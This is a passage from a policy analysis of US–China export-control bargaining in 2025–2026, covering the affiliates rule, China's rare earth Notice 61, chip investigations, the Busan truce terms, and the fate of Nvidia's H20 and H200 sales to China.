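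If B owned 14 percent of C, the total would be 49 percent and the rule would not apply. BIS still told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. Exporters also had to investigate their customers' owners, and BIS could penalise them for an illegal shipment even if it was an honest mistake.

The data company WireScreen (2025) estimated that the rule extended the restrictions from about 1,300 listed Chinese parties to more than 20,000 Chinese companies. BIS expected only about 245 additional licence applications a year. Both figures can be right, because a supplier that expects a refusal will often drop the customer without applying. The rule probably had little effect on AI chips, since exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced ones to any company with a Chinese parent. It mattered more for chipmaking equipment, software and ordinary components.

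MOFCOM protested roughly an hour after the rule appeared, according to Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”*. Xinhua's *China urges US to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025) reported that the ministry accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and disrupting supply chains, and promised "necessary measures".

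The first charge is weak as an objection to this rule. If the United States has good reason to keep an item from a company, it has much the same reason to keep it from a subsidiary that the company controls. MOFCOM can still argue that the parent should never have been on the list. Its complaint about disruption is stronger, because ownership records are often incomplete and the rule took effect at once, although a temporary licence covered some transactions until November 28.

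MOFCOM also objected to the timing. Geopolitechs writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have promised in Madrid that Washington would keep its existing technology restrictions but add no new ones. No text of such a promise has been published. Whatever Bessent had said, adding thousands of companies to the controls two weeks after the talks was bound to look like bad faith to Beijing.

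### China's rare earth controls of October 9

Ten days later, MOFCOM announced six sets of export controls, covering rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. The most important, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), also applied to goods made outside China. According to the law firm Jones Day (2025), China had never before used its own versions of the American rules on foreign-made goods and on companies owned by those on export-control lists.

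Under the notice, a foreign manufacturer would need MOFCOM's permission to export certain magnets, parts containing them, and materials for coating chips if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. For example, a Japanese company that used 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in a $200 magnet assembly, exactly 0.1 percent of its value, would need a Chinese permit to ship the assembly to a carmaker in Ohio. It would also have to give the carmaker a declaration stating that the Chinese rules applied to any further export.

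A second test covered listed items made abroad from Chinese rare earths using technology for mining, smelting, magnet making or recycling. The law firm Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) compares this test to the US foreign direct product rule and interprets the technology as Chinese.

| | United States | China, Notice 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with controlled content | Threshold as low as 0 percent, as MOFCOM points out | 0.1 percent of value, for listed rare earth items |
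| Foreign goods made with controlled technology | Foreign direct product rule | Rare earth processing and magnet technology |
| Companies owned by listed ones | 50 percent or more | 50 percent or more |
| Military buyers | Presumption of denial for many goods | Refusal in principle |
| Advanced chips | Presumption of denial for most sales to China under the 2022 rule | Case-by-case review of materials for making them |

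MOFCOM planned to individually review applications for materials used to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, a category that includes all of Nvidia's leading AI chips. It planned the same review for materials used in AI research with potential military uses. A supplier outside China might therefore have needed Beijing's permission to send coating material to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, just as TSMC needs Washington's permission to send advanced chips to China.

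A MOFCOM spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the affiliates rule, according to Mayer Brown. But Beijing had probably drafted much of the package before BIS acted, because six detailed announcements are hard to prepare in ten days. Trump replied on October 10 by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff and export controls on "critical software", and suggested that he might cancel his meeting with Xi.

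### Investigations of American chip companies

China had also been opening legal cases against American chip companies. In December 2024, a week after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China's competition regulator began investigating Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the deal in 2020 with conditions. Antitrust lawyers quoted in Fox Business' *China says Nvidia violated antitrust law* said Nvidia had promised to keep supplying chips to China and to treat Chinese customers equally. US law then required Nvidia to stop selling its most advanced chips there, and Chinese regulators argued that this broke the promise.

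The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia on September 15, 2025, during the Madrid talks. Fortune (2025) reported that analysts saw the timing as an attempt to gain leverage. MOFCOM had opened two other cases on September 13. One was the investigation into whether US chip measures discriminate against China. The other examined whether American companies were dumping analog chips (selling them abroad at unfairly low prices). These older, simpler chips, made by companies such as Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, handle signals and power in cars and industrial equipment.

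Some evidence supported the dumping case. Geopolitechs reports that a Chinese industry group had submitted figures showing that imports of the American chips rose 37 percent from 2022 to 2024, while their prices fell 52 percent. But falling prices can hurt Chinese producers without being unfair. In October, about a week before the Busan meeting, MOFCOM sent American companies questionnaires asking for detailed data comparing their costs and profits in the two countries, according to Bloomberg's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025). The competition regulator had also begun investigating Qualcomm's purchase of Autotalks, a maker of communication technology for cars, on October 10.

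The White House announced after Busan that China would terminate its investigations of companies in the American chip supply chain, including the antitrust and anti-dumping cases. MOFCOM mentioned only an understanding on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises". Neither government gave a date for closing the cases, and the White House announcement does not show that China closed them. CTILS's *China launches anti-dumping probe into certain U.S. analog IC chips* gives the original deadline for the analog chip case as September 13, 2026, with a possible six-month extension.

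### The Busan terms

The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint text. The table compares the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) with MOFCOM's account, which attributes the detailed terms to the negotiators' meeting in Kuala Lumpur a few days before the summit.

| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| US fentanyl tariffs | US removes 10 percentage points | US removes 10 percent |
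| Other US tariffs | US keeps the higher "reciprocal" rates suspended until November 10, 2026, and retains 10 percent | US suspends 24 percent for another year |
| Chinese retaliatory tariffs | China suspends those announced since March 4, 2025 | China makes "corresponding adjustments" |
| Tariff exclusions | US extends some to November 10, 2026; China extends its process and keeps exclusions valid to the end of 2026 | Both extend certain exclusions |
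| Affiliates rule | US suspends it for one year | Same |
| October 9 controls | China suspends those on rare earths and related measures | China suspends them for one year and will "study and refine specific plans" |
| Earlier mineral controls | China issues general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Not mentioned |
| Other Chinese countermeasures | China suspends or removes those taken since March 4, including company blacklistings | Not mentioned |
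| Shipping and shipbuilding | US suspends its measures for one year; China removes its retaliation and sanctions | Both suspend their measures for one year |
| Chip investigations | China terminates them | At most covered by "individual cases" |
| Nexperia, a maker of basic chips | China helps its Chinese plants resume exports | Not named |
| Fentanyl | China stops shipping certain chemicals to North America and restricts others worldwide | The two sides cooperate |
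| Farm goods | China buys 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year from 2026 to 2028, and resumes buying sorghum and logs | The two sides expand agricultural trade |
| TikTok and investment | Not mentioned | China will "properly resolve" TikTok issues with the US, which made commitments on investment |

Most of the agreement consists of suspensions. The clearest permanent step is the American cut to the fentanyl tariff. The White House also describes some Chinese measures as ended, above all the chip investigations, but MOFCOM does not confirm this.

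The governments differ most over minerals. The White House said that general licences, which cover many shipments at once, amounted to "the de facto removal of controls" that China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of October 9, which left the April licensing system in place. China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but continued to prohibit exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. In November 2026 it extended the suspension only to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China can let these temporary permissions expire, so the controls have not been removed.

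Neither account mentions the advanced AI chip controls, the Ascend guidance, or China's complaint at the World Trade Organization. The exchange of the affiliates rule for the October controls mostly returned the two countries to their positions of late September, much as the London talks had mostly undone the restrictions of May and June.

Both governments also prepared to restore what they had suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) already included the amendments to restore the rule on November 10, 2026, so the bureau would have had to act to prevent its return. China suspended Notice 61 on November 7, 2025, before its provisions on foreign-made goods could take effect in December. The two governments have since extended the truce, and Global Trade Alert's *China* lists January 11, 2027 as the new start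 date for those provisions.

### China's use of the measures it condemns

On October 8, 2025, BIS added more Chinese organisations to the Entity List. MOFCOM responded by accusing Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction". At almost the same time, it announced in Notice 61 that foreign factories would need Chinese permits. The notice also barred exports that could improve a buyer's "potential military capabilities", a standard nearly identical to the American one that Czechoslovakia challenged in 1949.

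MOFCOM (2025) answered the charge of double standards by saying that its controls protected peace and prevented proliferation, that it had notified other governments in advance, and that it would approve all compliant applications for civilian use. It added that the American control list covered over 3,000 items and China's about 900, and that some American thresholds for foreign-made goods were 0 percent.

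China's promise to approve civilian exports differs from the American policy on AI chips, under which an ordinary Chinese internet company faced a presumption of denial. But nobody could test the promise, because China suspended the foreign-goods provisions before they took effect. China's April controls were not a ban either, yet slow licensing had shut down production in American factories.

Comparing the lists is less useful, because the number of entries does not affect whether a country may regulate a sale between two foreign companies. China is right that the US applies a 0 percent threshold to some goods, which makes American indignation hard to take seriously. But if long-arm jurisdiction is wrong in itself, China's version is wrong too, even with a higher threshold.

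MOFCOM described the rare earth controls as normal steps to refine China's export control system, though in the same statement it called China's new port fees "passive defense". China could have defended Notice 61 as a temporary countermeasure that it would drop if Washington dropped its own rules, which would have been consistent with its earlier objections. Instead, it claimed a lasting right to use such controls while condemning the United States for using them.

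China has continued to build that system during the truce. In June 2026 MOFCOM added 10 American organisations to its export control list after the United States expanded its list of alleged Chinese military companies. MOFCOM has also listed Japanese organisations, saying it wants to stop Japan's "remilitarization" (MOFCOM, 2026).

In the latest step, on October 16, 2026, China published a draft revision of its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. It would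 restrict technology for designing AI chips with stacked or closely packaged components, along with voiceprint recognition and some other AI technologies. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

The exemption resembles the one for open-weight models in the AI Diffusion Rule. A ban on exporting a defence ministry's AI agents is easy to justify on security grounds, but the solar additions are harder to justify that way. China would prohibit exports of technology for perovskite solar cells, an efficient new type in which Chinese companies lead the world. Cui Fan, a professor quoted by Global Times, said the catalogue safeguards China's "economic and technological rights and interests" and keeps others from "cherry-picking" its best technology. The United States makes much the same argument for preserving its leadership in AI, which China treats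 as a pretext.

MOFCOM said the revision was routine and did not target any country. It also invited public comment before adopting the draft, a step BIS has usually skipped with its chip rules. The proposed controls resemble American policy in their economic motive, but they apply to technology leaving China, so they do not by themselves repeat the long-arm jurisdiction of Notice 61.

### The case for and against negotiating over controls

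One argument for bargaining is that obtaining rare earth magnets for missiles and fighter jets improves US security. In London, the United States also gave up restrictions that it had imposed only weeks before. If officials had created them to bargain with, withdrawing them did little harm to security, and American companies regained their Chinese customers. TTNews reported that some China hardliners in Washington were relieved that the deal left out Nvidia's most advanced chips.

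Other critics, including Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official now at the Center for a New American Security, worried about the precedent. Gertz objected that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing, though he took no strong view on whether the particular restrictions mattered for security. He was right about China's interest in going further, since its negotiators in London already seemed to want AI chips included. In July the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H20, but a general willingness to bargain does not show that the London deal caused that decision.

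Bargaining can also delay controls that officials consider necessary. Before the London talks, according to TTNews, American officials were already debating how to time new measures, including a draft rule on subsidiaries, to avoid disrupting negotiations. When an agency justifies a restriction on security grounds and its own government then trades the restriction away, companies and allies have less reason to believe the next such justification. CSIS's *U.S.-China Trade Talks in London* (2025) cites the ethane restrictions as an example of how not to use economic pressure. They left tankers idle in American ports, and their connection to the Chinese military was remote.

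The loss of credibility could also have legal consequences, because World Trade Organization panels expect governments to invoke the security exception in good faith. China could cite Lutnick's remark about annoying China back as evidence that some of the restrictions had little to do with security.

Suspending the affiliates rule was a bigger concession than lifting the London restrictions. BIS had written in September that the old standard was "not sufficient" to protect national security, and in November it returned to that standard for a year. In its suspension notice, BIS said it would keep evaluating the security interests involved, but it did not explain why the risk had become acceptable. Unlisted subsidiaries also learned how long they had to stockpile goods before the rule was due to return. BIS usually avoids giving such warning.

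Washington gained a pause in Chinese controls that could have stopped production far beyond China. That was probably worth a one-year suspension, because the United States could do little to replace Chinese rare earths quickly. The bargain would be harder to defend if Washington kept renewing it without developing other suppliers, since China could then demand a larger concession at each renewal.

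## Nvidia's H20 and H200: chips the US allowed and China held back

In July 2025, Washington decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, an AI chip it had been blocking. In December, a few weeks after the Busan truce, it did the same for the much more powerful H200. China had asked for looser chip controls for years, but its own authorities hindered sales of both chips. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports into the mainland, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

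### A chip built to fit the rules

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. The limits at the time covered total processing performance (TPP) but not memory speed, so Nvidia cut TPP much more. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's TPP, but it reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 4.8 for the H200. This makes it good for running large models but poor for training them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said a bipartisan investigation had found that the H20 "played a significant role" in the rise of Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek.

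In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia and other companies that they needed licences to ship the H20 and similar chips to China. It told Nvidia that H20s might end up in Chinese supercomputers and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). The US government had also notified companies directly in August 2022, and China had objected to this practice in its complaint to the World Trade Organization. The licence requirement left Nvidia with unsold stock worth billions of dollars, Quartz reported.

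### Conflicting accounts of the July reversal

The US had restricted the sales indefinitely but changed course after three months. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. American officials then gave several explanations for the decision.

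Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified resuming H20 sales on July 15 by saying that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only reduce Nvidia's sales and push customers towards its rivals. But in the same interview he called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the same day that the United States had promised to resume H20 sales as part of "the magnets deal with the Chinese", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip" and also described the decision as part of the overall trade negotiation.

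A month earlier, just after the London talks, Bessent had told a Senate subcommittee the opposite: "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). He cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was tightening controls. When an interviewer asked him in July whether it had been a quid pro quo after all, he said it was "all part of a mosaic".

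Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that MOFCOM flatly denied that Washington had lifted the restriction at China's request. That denial is compatible with Lutnick's version, because he described what the Americans had offered, not what the Chinese had asked for. It is also compatible with The Japan Times' (2025) report that looser controls on advanced AI chips had been one of China's biggest requests in recent years, because a government that wants Nvidia's best chips has little reason to make a concession to get what Lutnick called its "fourth-best".

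No published text from Geneva or London mentions the H20, but three senior American officials publicly tied the decision to the trade talks. The rare earth negotiations therefore very probably played some part in it, along with Huang's lobbying. Bessent's technical reason was that Huawei had an equivalent chip, but he offered no evidence that Huawei had caught up between April and July. If Huawei already had such a chip in April, the restriction could do little to keep a supercomputer out of Chinese hands.

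The episode therefore supports China's charge that Washington uses security as a pretext, and unlike that spring's software and ethane restrictions, it involves an AI chip. It is weaker evidence about the H100 or Nvidia's newer chips. Sacks insisted that the policy of not selling China state-of-the-art chips remained in place.

On July 15 China's Foreign Ministry repeated that it opposed politicising and weaponising technology and trade. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American export controls negotiable and that "they have finally succeeded". He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines if the United States would trade its restrictions away.

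### Fifteen percent of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. Bessent suggested extending the arrangement to other industries. "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" he said, according to Fortune (2025).

The payment is hard to reconcile with the reason for the licence requirement. Giving the Treasury 15 percent of the price does not make the H20 less likely to end up in a military supercomputer, and if that risk was small enough to ignore, Nvidia should not have needed a licence. The best defence is that the risk was real but modest and the government wanted something in return for accepting it. This is coherent, but it implies that officials were weighing security against money. The arrangement was also legally doubtful, because the US Constitution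 forbids taxes on exports.

### The backdoor accusation

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that lets someone other than its owner monitor or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

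Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Its longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that such features would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found flaws that could have let attackers tamper with the system.

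The Chinese regulator cited no test of an H20 and no incident involving one. Its evidence was that the technology existed and that some Americans wanted to use it, which does not show that Nvidia had put it into a chip it was already selling. The regulator also conflated location tracking with remote shutdown, though a chip can report its location without having a switch that turns it off.

The worry about the future was more reasonable. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would have required location checks on controlled chips, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring such checks to detect smuggling. (Some researchers also see them as a way to verify international agreements.) If a Chinese company built its data centres on Nvidia chips, a later American law could oblige Nvidia to track them. Nvidia's denial covered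 the chips as they were, and the company could not promise what Congress would do. Nvidia already disliked the bill, and the summons gave it another commercial reason to oppose it.

Geopolitechs explains that a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and that a company can be fined at most 500,000 yuan for unfixed security flaws. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its products, and private companies also became wary of them. Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice (CTILS's *Experts* (2025)).

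Other parts of the Chinese government also steered buyers away from American chips. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had warned about foreign chips with deliberate backdoors and suggested using domestic chips in key confidential posts. In August, news reports described officials urging companies not to buy the H20, particularly for government work. Because this guidance was informal, companies had no order to challenge and didn't know clearly what they could still buy.

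American officials had made the H20 harder for Beijing to accept. Fortune (2025) quotes Lutnick as saying in July that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after he and Bessent described it as outdated and useful for holding back Huawei.

### The H200 decision and its conditions

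On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. BIS added the policy to its regulations on January 15, 2026, and now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, and Nvidia's B300 exceeds both.

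Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that go to China from anywhere else. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them. An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

BIS attached several other conditions:

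- Sales to China must not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them.
- The total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the model's launch. If they have bought a million H200s, China can have at most 500,000.
- An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from each shipment, in the United States.
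- Military, intelligence and weapons users may not receive the chips or rent time on them, and the buyer must explain how it will screen its customers.
- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not cover, unless BIS agrees.

The last condition, read literally, could stop Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models.

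BIS did not extend the new policy to Chinese companies abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could apply to use H200s in Shenzhen with a fair chance of approval, but an application for its data centre in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial. BIS may also have wanted to prevent Chinese companies from building up computing power in places where electricity and space are available and American oversight is already difficult. Keeping chips from the Chinese military would not by itself explain the difference, because the military can reach a site in Shenzhen far more easily than one in Malaysia.

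The conditions on customers are harder to reconcile with BIS's 2022 argument that sellers cannot tell where goods sold to China will end up. The 2026 rule relies heavily on exporters to certify where their goods will end up, using information from their Chinese customers. BIS reserved the right to check the certificates by any method it chose, but it did not explain why sellers could now know this.

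BIS also wrote that US policy recognises "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed America's. The 50 percent cap suits this aim because it limits how fast China can catch up, although it does not keep any individual chip out of a weapons laboratory.

### Licences, deliveries and the Hong Kong stockpile

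China's reluctance was visible before the rule took effect. On January 13, when BIS released the text, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks was already describing China as "rejecting" the H200.

By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the chip, but none had received it. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on July 14 that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). A unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had just received approval to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

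That month Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The total might stay below 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models. ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries in August. James's (2026) *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that each could have up to about 100,000 chips under their American licences, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place for them, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that it does not have the electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts before cooling.

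The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Another source in the article said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Small quantities also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter that ended on October 25, the company sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. If Nvidia charged about $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Large sales before the summer are unlikely, given Kessler's testimony. So Nvidia may still have owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the estimate of the stockpile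 may be too high.

On November 17, Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and forecast no further sales. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to Huang's departure and to the new US rule on remote access, issued the day before. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls on November 17. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

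A more mundane explanation is that Nvidia had no reason to ship more chips when Beijing would not admit those already waiting. The new leadership's caution may have made the decision easier, but a company with eager buyers and valid licences would have given up a lot of money by not shipping.

American officials disagreed that autumn. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In November, Bessent accused Lutnick's department of being too lax about technology exports to China, and Trump rejected the criticism, saying that Nvidia was not supplying its most advanced chips. Sputnik, which reported the quarrel in *英偉達臨時CEO：英偉達不再向中國供應H200人工智能芯片* (2026), is a Russian state agency with an interest in American disunity. China's industry ministry and state planning commission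 did not answer questions about the stockpile.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory speed, in terabytes per second | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| US restriction | Licence requirement from April 2025 | Presumption of denial until January 2026 |
| US decision to allow sales | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| Payment to the US government | 15 percent of revenue | 25 percent import tariff |
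| Chinese response | Summons over backdoors, informal guidance against buying | Limited approvals for training, large imports held up |

### Companies short of computing power, officials wary of dependence

Chinese AI companies want Nvidia's chips, and judging by the prices and the size of their orders, domestic chips do not meet their needs. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which BIS does not allow into China, cost over 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

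Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes a contest between officials who want to speed up AI development and "security hawks" who will accept American chips only as a short-term bridge to a domestic industry. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published in May 2026, she proposed judging who was winning by how many H200s were delivered and how they were used. By that measure the hawks were ahead in November, though not completely, since they had let in tens of thousands of chips while keeping out far more.

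Beijing's preference for using H200s only in training looks like a compromise between the two camps. Chinese chips have their weakest record in training large models, so a ban would hurt most there. Huawei's chips can already run models, as DeepSeek has shown, and that work provides steady demand for them. If Nvidia supplied that market too, Huawei would lose customers just as developers were beginning to write software for its chips.

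The policy deprives China of a lot of computing power. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 600,000 of them would add about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei expects to make in 2026. Beijing has chosen to go without most of that while Chinese companies pay triple for smuggled servers.

In the same forum, Aidan Powers-Riggs of the think tank CSIS suggested another reason for hesitation. TSMC makes every H200, so buying them ties Chinese AI more closely to factories in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. He thinks Chinese leaders could excuse relying on Nvidia as a temporary necessity, but that relying on Taiwan would remind them how indispensable the island has become.

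### What the refusals imply about China's objections

China's decision to hold back the chips does not prove, as Americans might conclude, that Beijing never wanted them and complained about the controls for effect. The government's interests differ from those of Chinese companies, and it may well want Blackwell chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines more than the H200. A buyer can also object to a ban and then decline an offer that comes with a 25 percent charge, a US inspection and a requirement to give BIS a list of its customers. Companies have reason to value this supply less than a reliable one because Washington has cut it off once and could do so again.

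Some of China's arguments have nevertheless become much weaker. The ministries accuse Washington of using commercial decisions as tools of foreign policy, but Chinese officials now decide how many H200s Tencent may import and what it may use them for. MOFCOM has also complained that the controls harm companies and disrupt supply chains, but in autumn 2026 the Chinese government was itself the immediate obstacle to Chinese companies obtaining several hundred thousand H200s.

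Beijing's fear of dependence is also a broad national security argument. It covers ordinary internet companies, relies on what a foreign supplier might do in future and protects a domestic industry, and China condemns the American controls on all three grounds. China can reply that a country has more right to decide what it imports than to dictate what others may buy. That difference is real, because refusing to import a chip does not restrict factories in third countries. But China would then be defending its restrictions as an exercise of sovereignty, and Washington defends control over its own exports in the same way.

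The refusals also strengthen China's position in negotiations, whether or not anyone planned it. In 2025, American officials treated access to Nvidia chips as something they could trade for rare earth magnets. That access is worth little as a concession if Beijing leaves the chips in a Hong Kong warehouse. Washington would have to offer better chips or something else, while China's rare earths have kept their bargaining value. Bargaining was probably not the main motive, though, because the refusals hurt Chinese developers. The pattern of approvals better fits a government that wants American chips on its own terms, in quantities that do not threaten Huawei, and only for as long as it needs them.

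### The American argument over selling

Supporters believe the sales slow China's move to its own technology. Bessent fears a "digital Belt and Road", in which Huawei equips data centres around the world, much as Chinese companies have built ports and railways. If Chinese developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to improve its products at home and sell them abroad. Kessler said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security), and the revenue can pay for Nvidia's research on its next chips. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

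Opponents answer that the chips improve a rival's AI now. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on his committee, warned in January 2025 that even the H20 could help China develop advanced AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that American startups and universities were waiting months for chips while Nvidia served China. BIS later tried to address that complaint with its conditions on supply. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump in July 2026 of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". He pointed out that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

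The case for selling Nvidia chips to China depends largely on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. In 2026 they mostly add to them, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Selling an H200 to Tencent therefore gives China more computing power without taking a sale from Huawei, which favours the opponents. Supporters are concerned with a later time, when Huawei can fill its orders and needs customers who are willing to leave Nvidia's software. Their argument would be strong if Beijing let Chinese companies buy freely, but Beijing restricts their purchases.

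Beijing does not want Chinese companies to depend on American chips, and American officials who talk about addiction have given it one more reason not to. It limits H200s to training, where China's own industry is weakest, and reserves other work for domestic chips, which protects Huawei's market. Washington therefore gains little of the dependence that was supposed to justify the sales. The restrictions have also kept the danger small so far, because the few H200s that Beijing has admitted add only modestly to what Chinese companies already have.

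## The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026, and Xi Jinping came to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and extended the Busan truce by two months. China's published lists of outcomes from both summits do not mention the AI chip controls, and neither does the White House's account of the first.

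### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

Before the visit, the conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) expected China to ask for looser export controls as well as lower tariffs. MOFCOM published *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the Preliminary Outcomes* on May 16, and the White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) a day later.

| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on AI chips | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
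| Tariff cuts | Not mentioned | Equal cuts on products of concern to each side, agreed in principle |
| Rare earths and other minerals | China will address US concerns about shortages, and about its limits on selling processing equipment and technology | Not mentioned |
| Aircraft | China approves a first purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft | China buys aircraft, number not given; US guarantees the supply of engines and parts |
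| Farm purchases | At least $17 billion a year through 2028 (less in 2026, for the part-year), on top of soybeans | More trade in both directions, no amount |
| US beef and poultry | China has restored access | China will work on US concerns |
| Chinese dairy, seafood and potted plants | Not mentioned | US will work on China's complaints |
| Board of Trade and Board of Investment | Agreed | Agreed |

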